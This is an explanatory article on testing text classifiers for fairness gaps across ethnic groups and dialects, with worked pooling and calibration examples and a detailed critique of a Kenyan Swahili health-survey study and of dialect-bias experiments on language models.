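pooled estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the size of the group, and k sets how strongly the estimate moves toward the overall rate. Suppose the overall rate is 50% and k is 40. A group of 20 people with a measured rate of 30% has a w of one third, so its pooled estimate is 43%. A group of 242 people with the same measured rate has a w of 0.86, so its pooled estimate is 33%.

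The value of k should come from the data. If the groups' true rates vary a lot, k is small and each group's estimate stays close to its observed rate. A k of about 40 fits groups whose true rates have a standard deviation of about 8 points. This variation is hard to estimate from only a handful of ethnic groups, so a tester should try several values of k.

Pooled estimates usually have smaller errors on average across many groups, but they can be worse for one unusual group. If the true rate in the group of 20 is 30%, pooling hides most of its 20-point gap. A report should therefore also give the unpooled rates and group sizes.

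Researchers disagree about how far to rely on partial pooling, which is usually a Bayesian method. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) combines Bayesian modelling with statistical guarantees so that testers can also examine very small subgroups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* accepts that Bayesian models may give more accurate estimates but prefers hypothesis tests and confidence intervals because they allow a clearer statistical and ethical evaluation. It also calls for measures that encourage developers to collect more data.

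That last concern applies to any test that a developer passes by finding no significant gap, since the easiest way to pass is to test very few people. The ratio of 1.20 with 20 people in the small group would pass. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Then 20 people would be too few to pass, and the developer would have a reason to test more.

### Equal rates or equal errors

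None of these calculations settles which gap a developer should try to close. Some people aim for equal positive-prediction rates and others for equal error rates, and a classifier usually can't have both. If two groups have the same error rates, their positive-prediction rates differ by:

(true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × difference in base rates

In the first worked example, the gap is (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.08, the difference between 50% and 42%. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier's true positive rate equals its false positive rate.

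The best argument for comparing rates is that the "correct" labels may themselves be unfair, as when annotators take a joking "Tweaa" for an insult. Comparing rates can reveal this because it doesn't use the labels. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) makes a related case for scrutinising hiring software. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that such tools learn from data that doesn't sufficiently reflect all workers and can shut out qualified people. But under the law that Burrows defends, an unequal rate is a reason to investigate whether the tool measures what the job requires, and doesn't oblige the employer to make the rates equal.

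Forcing a classifier to flag the same share of messages from each community can do harm when the labels are right. Suppose 100 of 200 messages from one community and 60 of 200 from another are urgent, and a classifier flags exactly those messages. To flag 80 from each community instead, it would have to miss 20 urgent messages from the first and flag 20 non-urgent ones from the second.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflects disparities between them. If the sample is skewed, comparing the groups may be invalid unless the tester can explain how it became skewed.

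For example, suppose a classifier finds 90% of plainly worded urgent messages and 50% of vague ones, regardless of which community they come from. If 80% of urgent messages are plain in one community and 40% are plain in another, the true-positive rates are 82% and 66%. The researchers suggest methods such as weighting, which could give both communities the same mix of messages. The gap would then disappear, so the developer would know to work on vague messages. But the second community's patients would still wait longer, so the unweighted gap is the measure of harm.

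A third aim is calibration, which means that a score has the same meaning in every group. It was part of the dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica called the tool biased because error rates differed between Black and white defendants. The company behind it, now called Equivant, replied that the scores were equally accurate within each group and well calibrated. Both descriptions can be true of the same scores, as in this example with 200 people in each group:

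| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, labelled "yes" | 100 people, 80 of them correctly | 50 people, 40 of them correctly |
| Score 0.2, labelled "no" | 100 people, 80 of them correctly | 150 people, 120 of them correctly |
| True-positive rate | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| False-positive rate | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 130 (8%) |

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the correct label is "yes" in both groups, but the classifier misses far more of the true "yes" cases in group B than in group A. When base rates differ, no imperfect classifier can have both calibrated scores and equal error rates.

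The choice of gap should depend on what the labels are for. If a clinic uses them to find urgent messages, the true-positive gap matters most, because a missed message can delay care. If a platform uses them to remove posts, the false-positive gap shows which group has a larger share of its harmless posts removed. In both cases, the positive-prediction rates are also worth comparing, in case the labels treated as correct are biased.

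For an opinion survey, each group's positive-prediction rate should match its base rate. Neither equal positive-prediction rates nor equal error rates across groups guarantee this. In the first worked example, the classifier correctly reports group A's share as 50%, but reports 42% for group B, where the true share is 30%. The published gap between the groups would be 8 points instead of the true 20, even though the classifier's error rates are identical in both groups.

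## Ethnic groups writing the same language: the Kenyan Swahili study

The main evidence on gaps between ethnic groups in an African language is the Kenyan study that Oketch and colleagues posted in August 2025. They tested nine models on Kenyans' Swahili answers to health questions and compared the results for Kikuyu and Kamba respondents with those for everyone else. On most tasks the models were only slightly better than guessing, which makes the group comparisons hard to interpret.

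### The survey

The survey adapts one that Abbasi, Dobolyi and colleagues gave to 8,502 people in the United States for *Constructing a Psychometric Testbed for Fair Natural Language Processing* (2021). A certified translator put the questions into Swahili, and two experts checked them for fluency and cultural fit. After a pilot with 125 people, the researchers recruited and paid 2,170 Kenyans through GeoPoll, a survey platform that reaches people on their mobile phones.

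For each of four topics, respondents answered scored questions and then wrote a few sentences about it, producing about 8,700 short texts.

| Task | What the score measures | What people wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | How uneasy they feel about visiting a doctor | What worries them most at the doctor's office |
| Trust | How far they trust doctors | Why they trust or distrust their doctor |
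| Literacy | How well they think they understand health information | How able they feel to find and understand it |
| Numeracy | How well they handle numbers in health matters, such as a thermometer reading | An experience that showed their medical knowledge |

The largest groups were Kikuyu (29.59% of respondents), Luhya (15.30%), Luo (13.82%), Kamba (11.15%) and Kalenjin (8.29%). That is about 642 Kikuyu respondents but only 242 Kamba and 180 Kalenjin.

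The respondents were younger and better educated than Kenyan adults in general. Their average age was 30, only 2.5% were over 50, and 73% had at least a college degree. People with degrees have had years of schooling in standard Swahili, so their writing may differ less between ethnic groups than other Kenyans' writing. If so, the study would understate the gaps. The demographic questions Oketch and colleagues list don't include home language, so researchers can't use them to check whether a gap follows ethnic identity or the language people grew up speaking.

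### How accurate the models were

Eight of the nine models were pretrained. Four of these are fine-tuned encoders, including SwahBERT, which was trained on Swahili text, and four are prompted models. The ninth is logistic regression, a much older method whose only source of Swahili is the training answers. It learns a weight for each word and each sequence of two or three words in them.

These are the AUCs for sorting people into "high" and "low" on each task, averaged over the five test folds:

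| Model | Trust | Literacy | Numeracy | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.711 | 0.603 | 0.563 | 0.558 |
| AfriBERTa | 0.650 | 0.604 | 0.570 | 0.585 |
| SwahBERT | 0.636 | 0.578 | 0.536 | 0.567 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.647 | 0.572 | 0.525 | 0.557 |
| mBERT | 0.649 | 0.559 | 0.585 | 0.543 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.566 | 0.538 | 0.527 | 0.483 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.639 | 0.546 | 0.522 | 0.503 |
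| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.563 | 0.533 | 0.523 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.608 | 0.539 | 0.502 | 0.517 |

Only nine of the 36 figures are above 0.60, and seven of those are for trust. The scores typically varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between folds, so most differences between neighbouring models mean little.

Trust is probably the easiest task because of its question. When asked why they trust or distrust a doctor, people will often write "ninamwamini" (I trust them) or "simwamini" (I don't trust them), and even a program that only counts words can use those words to classify the answer. The anxiety question asks everyone what worries them, so calm people write about worries too, and the numeracy question doesn't ask for anything involving numbers.

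The yes/no format also seems to have lowered the prompted models' scores. When the researchers asked for a number between 0 and 1 instead, Llama 3.1 405B's answers had a correlation of 0.541 with people's real trust scores, the best result of any model. If both sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped, that correlation would correspond to an AUC of about 0.75, compared with the 0.608 that Llama got with "Yes" and "No". The real trust scores are skewed, so this is only a rough conversion. Asking for a number didn't help on numeracy. Llama's correlation was 0.039 and Qwen2.5 72B's was 0.023, so neither model could identify from the texts who was good with numbers.

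### The comparison with English

Abbasi and colleagues used the same four questions in English and got much better results:

| Task | English, BERT | Swahili, best encoder | English, logistic regression | Swahili, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.845 | 0.650 | 0.788 | 0.711 |
| Literacy | 0.798 | 0.604 | 0.732 | 0.603 |
| Numeracy | 0.776 | 0.585 | 0.693 | 0.563 |
| Anxiety | 0.723 | 0.585 | 0.652 | 0.558 |

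Logistic regression's AUC is 0.08 to 0.13 lower in Swahili than in English. The model has no pretraining in either language, so a shortage of Swahili text on the web can't be the cause. Oketch and colleagues suggest that text classification in Swahili may be markedly behind English, but that can't fully explain the gap between the languages.

The datasets differ in several ways that could explain this drop. The English models trained on about 5,950 people's answers in each round, and the Swahili models on about 1,740. The English answers averaged 179 to 226 characters, depending on the question, and the Swahili answers 121 to 128. The American respondents were also ten years older on average. Translated rating scales may not measure quite the same thing in Kenya. Each study also split people at its own median, so "high anxiety" doesn't refer to the same level of anxiety in both.

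Pretraining may matter as well. In English, BERT beat logistic regression by 0.06 to 0.08 on every task. In Swahili, the best encoder was 0.06 worse than logistic regression on trust and at most 0.03 better on the other tasks. But the Swahili encoders were also harder to fine-tune, because they had only 1,740 short answers to learn from, compared with 5,950 longer ones in English. Retraining the English models on 1,740 answers cut to the length of the Swahili ones could separate the two causes. If BERT's advantage over logistic regression remained, weak Swahili pretraining would be the more likely explanation.

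### The numeracy gap for Kamba respondents

The researchers divided the positive-prediction rate for non-Kamba respondents by the rate for Kamba respondents, and made the same comparison for Kikuyu respondents. Most of the ratios were close to 1. The exception was numeracy, where Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B both predicted high numeracy for non-Kamba respondents more than 1.2 times as often as for Kamba respondents.

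Those two models had numeracy AUCs of 0.502 and 0.522, so their labels carried almost no information about numeracy. No clinic should use them, whatever the ratio. The gap could still be real, since even a useless classifier can label one group differently because of its wording. But a classifier that worked would have to rely on different features of the text, so this result is weak evidence of how it would label Kamba writers.

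The paper gives the ratios without the rates behind them. They can be estimated from the models' F1 scores by assuming that half the respondents were "high", that F1 refers to the "yes" class, and that the AUC comes from the yes/no replies. On numeracy, Llama's F1 was 0.653 and Qwen's was 0.532. Together with the AUCs, these imply that Llama said "yes" to about 94% of people and Qwen to about 52%. A ratio of 1.2 would then mean the following:

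| Model | Other respondents labelled "yes" | Kamba respondents labelled "yes" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 79% | 16 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53% | 44% | 9 points |

On these estimates, Llama's gap remains statistically significant after a correction for the two dozen or so ratios the researchers probably calculated, but Qwen's does not. The two results also come from the same 242 people, so they aren't independent.

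The estimates also make some of the ratios close to 1 less reassuring. The same calculation suggests that Llama labelled about 96% of respondents highly anxious. A model that labels nearly everyone this way will usually have a ratio close to 1, because it hardly distinguishes between people.

### Possible causes of the numeracy gap

Oketch and colleagues suggest that non-Kamba respondents may have described numeracy in phrases closer to the patterns the models had learned, but they don't test this. Their analysis of how features such as loanwords relate to errors covers only the four fine-tuned encoders, not the two models that showed the gap.

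Other explanations are at least as plausible. The Kamba respondents may have been younger or less educated than the rest, or may have written shorter answers. A model that rated long, fluent answers as more numerate would then rate the other groups higher, even if nothing specific to Kamba writing affected its ratings. The choice of worked examples could also matter, since each prompt contained only three. If the gap disappeared among people with the same education and answers of similar length, phrasing specific to Kamba writers would be an unlikely cause.

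The paper also doesn't report how many people in each ethnic group actually had "high" scores. Without these base rates, a ratio of 1.2 could reflect a real difference in test results between groups. That seems unlikely, because the models could barely tell high scorers from low scorers and so had little chance of picking up a group difference. The missing base rates would be a serious problem for a more accurate classifier.

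In the American study, BERT gave non-white respondents a "high numeracy" label less than 0.7 times as often as white respondents, a larger disparity than in the Kenyan study. BERT's AUC of 0.776 was high enough that someone might use it. But Abbasi and colleagues cite health research in which low numeracy scores were more common in some racial groups, as well as among older and poorer people. Some of the disparity may therefore come from differences in test scores and some from BERT's errors, and the ratio doesn't show how much comes from each.

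### SwahBERT's trust rankings

The largest group gap in the paper is in how respondents are ranked, rather than in yes/no labels. For SwahBERT, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B, the researchers calculated ΔxAUC, which compares how often each group's real "yes" cases outrank the other group's "no" cases. On trust, SwahBERT's ΔxAUC was about 0.3 in favour of Kamba respondents. A gap of that size would occur, for example, if trusting Kamba respondents outranked distrustful people from another group 79% of the time, while trusting people from that group outranked distrustful Kamba respondents only 49% of the time.

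A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If half the Kamba respondents were in the "high trust" class and the figure uses all five test folds, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.38. SwahBERT's trust AUC of 0.636 is modest but clearly better than guessing. The trust gap is stronger evidence of a difference between groups than the numeracy ratios are.

A ΔxAUC of 0.3 is harder to reconcile with the study's other results. To produce it, SwahBERT must have given Kamba respondents generally higher trust scores, which would normally lead to more "yes" labels. If the scores followed a bell curve and the threshold was in the middle, about 72% of Kamba respondents would get a "yes" when 50% of the others did, and the ratio of the two rates would be 0.70. Yet the paper describes most ratios as close to 1 and names only numeracy as an exception. Both results could be right if the threshold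 was far from most people's scores, but the paper doesn't discuss the mismatch.

In Oketch and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5 72B has a slightly higher trust AUC than SwahBERT (0.639 versus 0.636), although they call SwahBERT's the highest in this comparison. The difference is far smaller than the variation between folds, so the two models are effectively tied. The researchers also report that Qwen was much less biased, so their mistake gives the false impression that a model has to be more biased to be more accurate on trust.

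Their results don't fit well with their other suggestion, that models adapted to a language can entrench privilege by mirroring "the linguistic norms of dominant communities". Kikuyu respondents were by far the largest group in the survey, and Kamba respondents were the fourth-largest. On literacy, SwahBERT ranked Kikuyu respondents lower than others, with a ΔxAUC of −0.24, while Qwen2.5 72B ranked them higher on the same answers, at about +0.14. The direction of the gap depends on the model, so a general advantage for the largest community can't explain it. SwahBERT was the only encoder in this comparison, so the result can't show whether language-specific models are more biased than others.

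The researchers also acknowledge that they balanced the five folds by label but not by ethnic group, so some models may have trained on fewer Kamba answers than others. The effect is probably small, because random assignment would usually put between 37 and 60 Kamba respondents in each test fold, leaving at least about 180 for training. It would be more useful to repeat the fine-tuning several times and see whether SwahBERT's ΔxAUC stays near 0.3.

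### Combining ethnic group with other attributes

Oketch and colleagues also looked at combinations of ethnic group, gender, age, education and income, following the approach of Lalor, Yang and colleagues (2022) in *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*. They reduced each attribute to two categories, one labelled "protected" and the other "privileged". Ethnic groups were split into Bantu and non-Bantu. They left out 102 responses with unclear information, such as an income of "not sure". This part of the study covers only the four fine-tuned encoders.

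They conclude that unfairness grows as attributes are combined. Their main example is mBERT on anxiety. In the body of the paper, its disparate impact ratio falls from about 0.83 for single attributes to below 0.72 for all five together. The appendix, which stops at three attributes, gives 0.90 for single attributes, 0.86 for pairs and 0.83 for combinations of three.

The paper doesn't explain why the two starting points differ, but its descriptions of the method point to some possible reasons:

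- The body of the paper compares groups that are opposite on every attribute, such as non-Bantu women with Bantu men. The appendix seems to compare non-Bantu women with everyone else, including non-Bantu men and Bantu women.
- The body treats gender as the base attribute, which suggests that every combination includes it. There are four such pairs. The appendix uses all ten possible pairs.
- The body treats people with lower incomes as protected, while the appendix is ambiguous about which side of the income line is protected.

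The second point can't explain a difference for single attributes unless the body used only gender at that level, but it could help explain differences for pairs and larger combinations.

Outside that one example, the appendix gives little support to the conclusion. It reports 16 combinations of model and task. From single attributes to combinations of three, the average ratio moved closer to 1 in 11 of them, stayed equally far from it in two and moved away in three. Apart from mBERT on anxiety, the moves away were only 0.01. These are the results for XLM-RoBERTa, which had the ratios furthest from 1 on literacy and trust, alongside mBERT's:

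| Model and task | Single attributes | Pairs | Combinations of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, anxiety | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| mBERT, literacy | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, literacy | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trust | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.16 |

All 48 ratios in the appendix lie between 0.81 and 1.19. But they appear to be averages over several combinations, and ratios of 0.7 and 1.3 would average to 1. Individual combinations could therefore still have large gaps, and the body of the paper does describe a widening spread on trust and literacy.

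Chance would also widen the spread, because each added attribute makes the groups smaller. Suppose that 30% of respondents were non-Bantu, 40% were over 30, and all five attributes were unrelated. Only about 24 people would then be older, non-Bantu women with less education and lower incomes. If 43% of them got a "yes" against 60% of everyone else, the ratio would be 0.72, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.45 to 1.14. The researchers excluded only groups with fewer than two members, and two is far too few for a reliable rate.

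None of these averages isolates ethnicity either, so they can't show whether mBERT disadvantages any particular ethnic group. The single-attribute figure combines ethnic group with gender, age, education and income, so mBERT's 0.90 on anxiety could come mostly from age or education. The paper's description of the people mBERT treats worst mentions "non-Kamba" respondents, although this analysis grouped respondents only as Bantu or non-Bantu.

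### The fairness violation scores

For the same combinations, the paper reports the fairness violation score of Yang and colleagues, which is based on true-positive rates. Of the 48 scores, 22 are exactly zero. By the paper's definition, a zero means that the model found exactly the same share of real "yes" cases in every subgroup. With about 2,000 people and subgroups of many different sizes, this is very unlikely to happen even once unless the model gives everyone the same label, which these models didn't do. For example, AfriBERTa's scores on literacy are all zero, but its disparate impact ratios are 0.93 and 0.94, so its positive-prediction rates differed between groups.

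The nonzero scores for single attributes are always 0.20, 0.40 or 0.60, and those for pairs and combinations of three are always multiples of 0.10. There are five single attributes, ten possible pairs and ten possible combinations of three, so the scores look like shares of the comparisons that failed some test, such as a limit on the disparate impact ratio. Only the code or a correction from the researchers could confirm this.

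The difference matters most for XLM-RoBERTa on trust, where the score rises from 0.60 for single attributes to 0.80 for combinations of three. If the score follows the paper's definition, the model's true-positive rate for some subgroup is 80 percentage points away from the overall rate. If the score is instead the share of combinations that failed a test, eight of the ten failed, perhaps by a small margin.

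Some of the scores also fall as attributes are added, which is hard to explain under the definition. SwahBERT's score on literacy, for example, falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and then to zero. A group's true-positive rate is an average of the rates of its parts, so when a group is split, at least one part must be at least as far from the overall rate as the whole group was. A score that covered every subgroup could therefore hardly fall. It would be a mistake to quote these scores as gaps in true-positive rates until someone explains how the researchers calculated them.

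### The later conference paper

*Cultural Artifacts, Tribal Heterogeneity, and Language Models* (Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi, 2025), a short paper at the International Conference on Information Systems (ICIS), uses the same data from 2,170 respondents. Its abstract reports disparate impact across ethnic groups and consistent errors on texts with features such as Sheng or code-mixing. Because the data is the same, these findings don't independently confirm the August results.

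According to the abstract, the respondents came from more than 20 ethnic groups. The five largest made up 78% of the sample, so the remaining 16 or more shared about 470 people, an average of roughly 30 each. Most of those groups are too small for anyone to measure a gap reliably, even with the full dataset.

The two papers differ on which models work best. The August paper found no type of model consistently better. According to the ICIS abstract, "domain-adapted" encoders beat general-purpose large language models both at predicting scores and at sorting people into "high" and "low". The August AUCs support the claim about sorting, since the best encoder beat the best prompted model on all four topics, though by only 0.011 on trust. For predicting scores, the best model depends on the measure. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest correlation with the real scores on trust, literacy and anxiety,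 while an encoder had the smallest average error on trust, anxiety and numeracy. The ICIS abstract also lists mBERT as one of its encoders, but mBERT is a general multilingual model not adapted to Swahili or health.

Oketch and colleagues released their data and code, but no other team appears to have published a replication or reanalysis. Researchers could address several of the open questions without new interviews by counting the real "high" scores in each ethnic group, comparing Kamba respondents with others of the same age and education, and checking how the code calculates the fairness violation scores. A new survey would be needed to find out whether the trust gap appears among other Kamba writers or in other kinds of Swahili text.

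## How phrasing and dialect change predictions

A classifier can assign different labels to two responses that express the same view in different words. Oketch and colleagues suspected that this caused the numeracy gap for Kamba respondents. To show that wording causes a gap, researchers need evidence that one community uses certain words or grammar more than another, and that this wording changes the classifier's output when the meaning stays the same.

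### How one word can produce a gap

Logistic regression, the simplest model in the Kenyan study, makes the mechanism easy to follow. It adds up the weights it has learned for the words in a text and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A neutral text, with a total of 0, has a "yes" score of 0.50. Adding a word with a weight of 1 raises the total to 1 and the score to 0.73.

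Suppose two groups hold the same views and write equally neutral texts, except that 40% of group A's texts and 10% of group B's contain this word. The average scores are:

- Group A: 0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.59
- Group B: 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.52

The gap of 0.07 equals the difference in how often the groups use the word (0.3) times the word's effect on the score (0.23). If either factor is zero, the word causes no gap.

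A small gap in average scores can become a large gap in labels. With a threshold of 0.6, only texts containing the word get a "yes", so the positive-prediction rates are 40% and 10%. With a threshold of 0.8, no text does, and the gap disappears. The word matters most in borderline texts. If the weights of the other words already add up to 2, the word raises the score only from 0.88 to 0.95.

During training, a word gains weight if it appears more often in "yes" texts than in "no" texts. It may do so because of its meaning, as with a word for "afraid", or because the people who used it happened to be anxious for other reasons. A word that never appeared in the training data has no weight. If members of one community describe their fear with such a word from their own language, the score may stay at 0.50, whereas the standard Swahili word would have raised it to 0.73.

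In fine-tuned encoders and prompted models, a word's effect on the prediction depends on the words around it, so testers can't look it up as a fixed weight. They have to compare predictions for texts with and without the word, or change the wording themselves.

### Swahili features and prediction errors

Oketch and colleagues had a team member fluent in Swahili read all the survey answers and mark 2,819 loanwords, 2,323 words from the languages of Kenya's ethnic groups (which they call "tribal lexicon"), 245 cases of code-mixing and 17 of Sheng. One of their Sheng examples, "dawa za kutesa", describes something tough or powerful, but a classifier of health texts could easily take it literally as "serious medication".

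For each answer, they subtracted the model's score from the person's questionnaire score to get the error. They then fitted this equation for each of the four fine-tuned encoders on each of the four topics:

error = b₀ + b₁ × Sheng + b₂ × tribal words + b₃ × loanwords + b₄ × code-mixing + remaining error

Each feature is 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if it doesn't. A positive coefficient means that the model's score is too low, relative to the questionnaire, when the feature is present. A negative one means that it is too high. These are the coefficients for trust in doctors:

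| Model | Loanwords | Tribal words | Code-mixing | Sheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 0.288 | 0.061 | 0.010 | 0.397 |
| mBERT | 0.300 | −0.497 | 0.112 | 0.162 |
| SwahBERT | 0.104 | −0.470 | 0.108 | −0.102 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.375 | 0.168 | 0.016 | 0.448 |

Loanwords are associated with underprediction in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and topic, and so is code-mixing. The models may be misreading such words, or people who use more loanwords may have had more schooling and actually score higher on numeracy. A model that gives everyone roughly the same score would underpredict their scores, whatever words they used. The equation doesn't include education or answer length, so it can't rule this out.

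The results for tribal words are better evidence that wording affects the models. The coefficients are negative on all four topics for mBERT and SwahBERT and positive on all four for AfriBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. The questionnaire scores are the same for every model, so they can't explain the opposite signs. On trust, mBERT must have given answers with tribal words higher scores, relative to other answers, than XLM-RoBERTa did.

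The evidence on Sheng is very weak. The largest coefficient is −1.414, for mBERT on anxiety, with a standard error of 0.433. With 2,170 answers per topic, the standard error of 0.019 for loanwords implies that the residuals have a standard deviation of at most about 0.45. A single Sheng answer would therefore produce a standard error of roughly 0.433. The paper also describes combinations of Sheng with other features as strong signs of underprediction, but these must be at least as rare as Sheng.

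The sizes of the other coefficients are doubtful too. If a fifth of the answers contained tribal words, a shift of 0.497 would by itself produce a typical error of about 0.20 on the trust scores, which run from 0 to 1, but mBERT's typical error was only 0.133. The researchers may have calculated these errors from the "high" and "low" labels instead of the scores. AfriBERTa's numeracy coefficients have the opposite problem, with standard errors about a twentieth of the other models', although its numeracy predictions were no more accurate. The signs of the coefficients are therefore safer to rely on than their sizes.

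The way Oketch and colleagues chose features also made them more likely to find a link with errors. They noticed other features, such as repeated words, but kept the four most associated with prediction errors, then tested for that association on the same answers. New answers would give a fairer test, especially if two people annotated them independently. With only one annotator, nobody can check whether a second reader would have recognised the same words, and someone who knows Luo but not Kamba could easily miss Kamba words.

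The equation doesn't include the writer's ethnic group, so none of these coefficients measures an ethnic gap. It also treats a Luo word and a Kamba word as the same feature. To find out whether tribal words contribute to SwahBERT's trust gap, researchers would need to know how often each group uses them. They could then add ethnic group to the equation and check whether the group difference shrinks when the word features are included.

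### Regional dialects

A dialect can differ from the standard language in many words, spellings and grammatical forms at once. For *Voices Unheard*, Ahia, Aremu and colleagues (2024) hired native speakers to rewrite 1,506 Standard Yorùbá sentences in three regional dialects (Ìjèbú, Ifè and Ìlàje). The plural pronoun "awon", for example, becomes "ighon" in Ifè and "àghan" in Ìlàje. The researchers then tested existing systems on translation into English, speech recognition, and translation from speech.

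| Task and system | Standard | Ìjèbú | Ifè | Ìlàje |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text translation, Google Translate | 43.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 12.7 |
| Text translation, NLLB-600M | 16.5 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Speech translation, SeamlessM4T | 13.2 | not tested | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Speech recognition errors, MMS (lower is better) | 72.5 | not tested | 85.4 | 83.8 |

The translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Google Translate was by far the best system in every dialect but still scored 58% to 71% lower than on Standard Yorùbá. Dialect may not explain the whole drop, because the standard sentences came from existing collections of news, talks and Bible study guides, and Google may have trained its system on some of them.

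Ahia and colleagues then fine-tuned systems on about 800 sentences per dialect. Translation scores rose by an average of 14 points for text and 5 for speech, and the speech recognition error rate fell by 20 points. A lack of dialect examples therefore probably explains much of the problem, although some of the improvement may have come from learning the kinds of text used in the test.

*Dialect Matters* (November 2026) reports a similar loss in Igala, a Nigerian language related to Yorùbá. A system trained on the prestigious Idah dialect scored 13.2 BLEU on Idah sentences but 8.5 on Ibaji ones. The data contains 25 versions of "good morning", including "Wola odudu" and "Wolodudu". A classifier trained on only one of these might not recognise the rest.

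These results are for translation. Classifiers may lose less accuracy because they may need only a few words of a text, while a translation system has to handle nearly all of them.

### The shortage of classification results

Classification scores by dialect are hard to find for African languages, and those for Arabic are hard to compare. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) combines existing tests for 281 language varieties. On sentiment, the best score was 94.6 for Tunisian Arabic and 58.9 for South Levantine Arabic. But the texts come from different datasets, so the 36-point difference is weak evidence of a gap between the dialects.

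Another test of Tunisian Arabic gave very different results. In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?*, Mahdi (2025) collected 100 social media comments written in Latin letters and prompted seven models to label each as positive, negative or neutral. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Mixtral 8×22B to 60% for GPT-4o mini, while always answering "positive" would have scored 37%. With only 100 comments, the confidence interval for the best result runs from about 50% to 69%.

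Mahdi wrote all the labels alone, and another annotator might have chosen differently for at least one of them. Mahdi translated the comment "Wallah chay yedaoekh" as "I swear, this is mind blowing" but labeled it "negative". A model could understand the comment as Mahdi translated it and still get the label wrong. The study also has no version of the comments in standard Arabic, so it can't show how much the dialect lowers accuracy.

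There seem to be no published classification scores by dialect for Igbo, Hausa, Swahili or Luhya. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned AfriBERTa classified emotions in Hausa text with 74% accuracy. It warns that the data is mostly standard Hausa and that the model may misclassify other dialects, but does not measure its accuracy on them. *Kencorpus* (2022) could be used for such a test in Luhya, since it contains material in three of the language's seventeen dialects (Lumarachi, Lulogooli and Lubukusu).

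### One word that needs two labels

The word "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. More training data can teach a classifier unfamiliar dialect words, but it can't fully solve the problem of words whose meaning varies by region. In a pilot search for hateful and abusive Hausa tweets for AfriHate, Muhammad and colleagues found that most of the tweets matching their keywords were neutral, partly because of words like this.

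Suppose 80 northerners greeting a friend and 20 southerners insulting someone all post the same short message containing "aboki". A classifier that sees only the text must give all 100 posts the same label. If it chooses "neutral", it is 80% accurate but misses every insult, and if it chooses "abusive", it flags every friendly greeting. Even perfect training labels wouldn't help, because the same text would correctly be labeled "neutral" in some posts and "abusive" in others.

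Longer messages often contain other clues. A developer could also give the classifier the writer's location, but it might then classify greetings from the many northerners who live in Lagos as insults.

Because abusive tweets were scarce, Muhammad and colleagues asked annotators to pick out tweets that were likely to be hateful or abusive before the main labelling. This gave them more examples of abuse, but friendly uses of "aboki" may be rarer in their data than on Twitter. A model trained on the data could associate the word with abuse too strongly.

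### Changing the wording while keeping the meaning

Texts by different people may differ in content as well as phrasing. A controlled rewording test removes the difference in content by giving a model two versions of the same message. Most such experiments from 2026 compare Standard American English with African American English, so their results may not hold for Swahili.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 35 pairs of short texts, 15 introductions and 20 messages, and asked 19 models yes/no questions about them. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in African American English:

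| Question | Change in "yes" answers (percentage points) | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Would you hire this person? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The first result, on professional tone, is the largest but also the most open to dispute. Törnberg considers the penalty unjustified, but "professional tone" could simply mean following the conventions of standard English. Anger and toxicity should depend on what the writer says, so the same argument doesn't justify those gaps. They are smaller, but more relevant to classifiers that moderate content or measure sentiment.

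In a second experiment, Törnberg kept the text the same and changed only a person's name. The effects were much smaller than those of dialect, and one went the other way. Models were 3 points more likely to call someone hireable if they had a typically Black name, but 31 points less likely if the text was in African American English. A test that only swapped names would have missed this larger bias. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice.

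Predictions can also depend on whether a model receives texts together or separately. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. Three models rated traits such as intelligence and rudeness from 1 to 5. The gaps between the dialects were larger when a model rated both versions together than when it rated each alone, although this pattern was less consistent in other versions of Llama. If a clinic asks a model to rank several messages in one prompt, a test on single messages could underestimate the gap.

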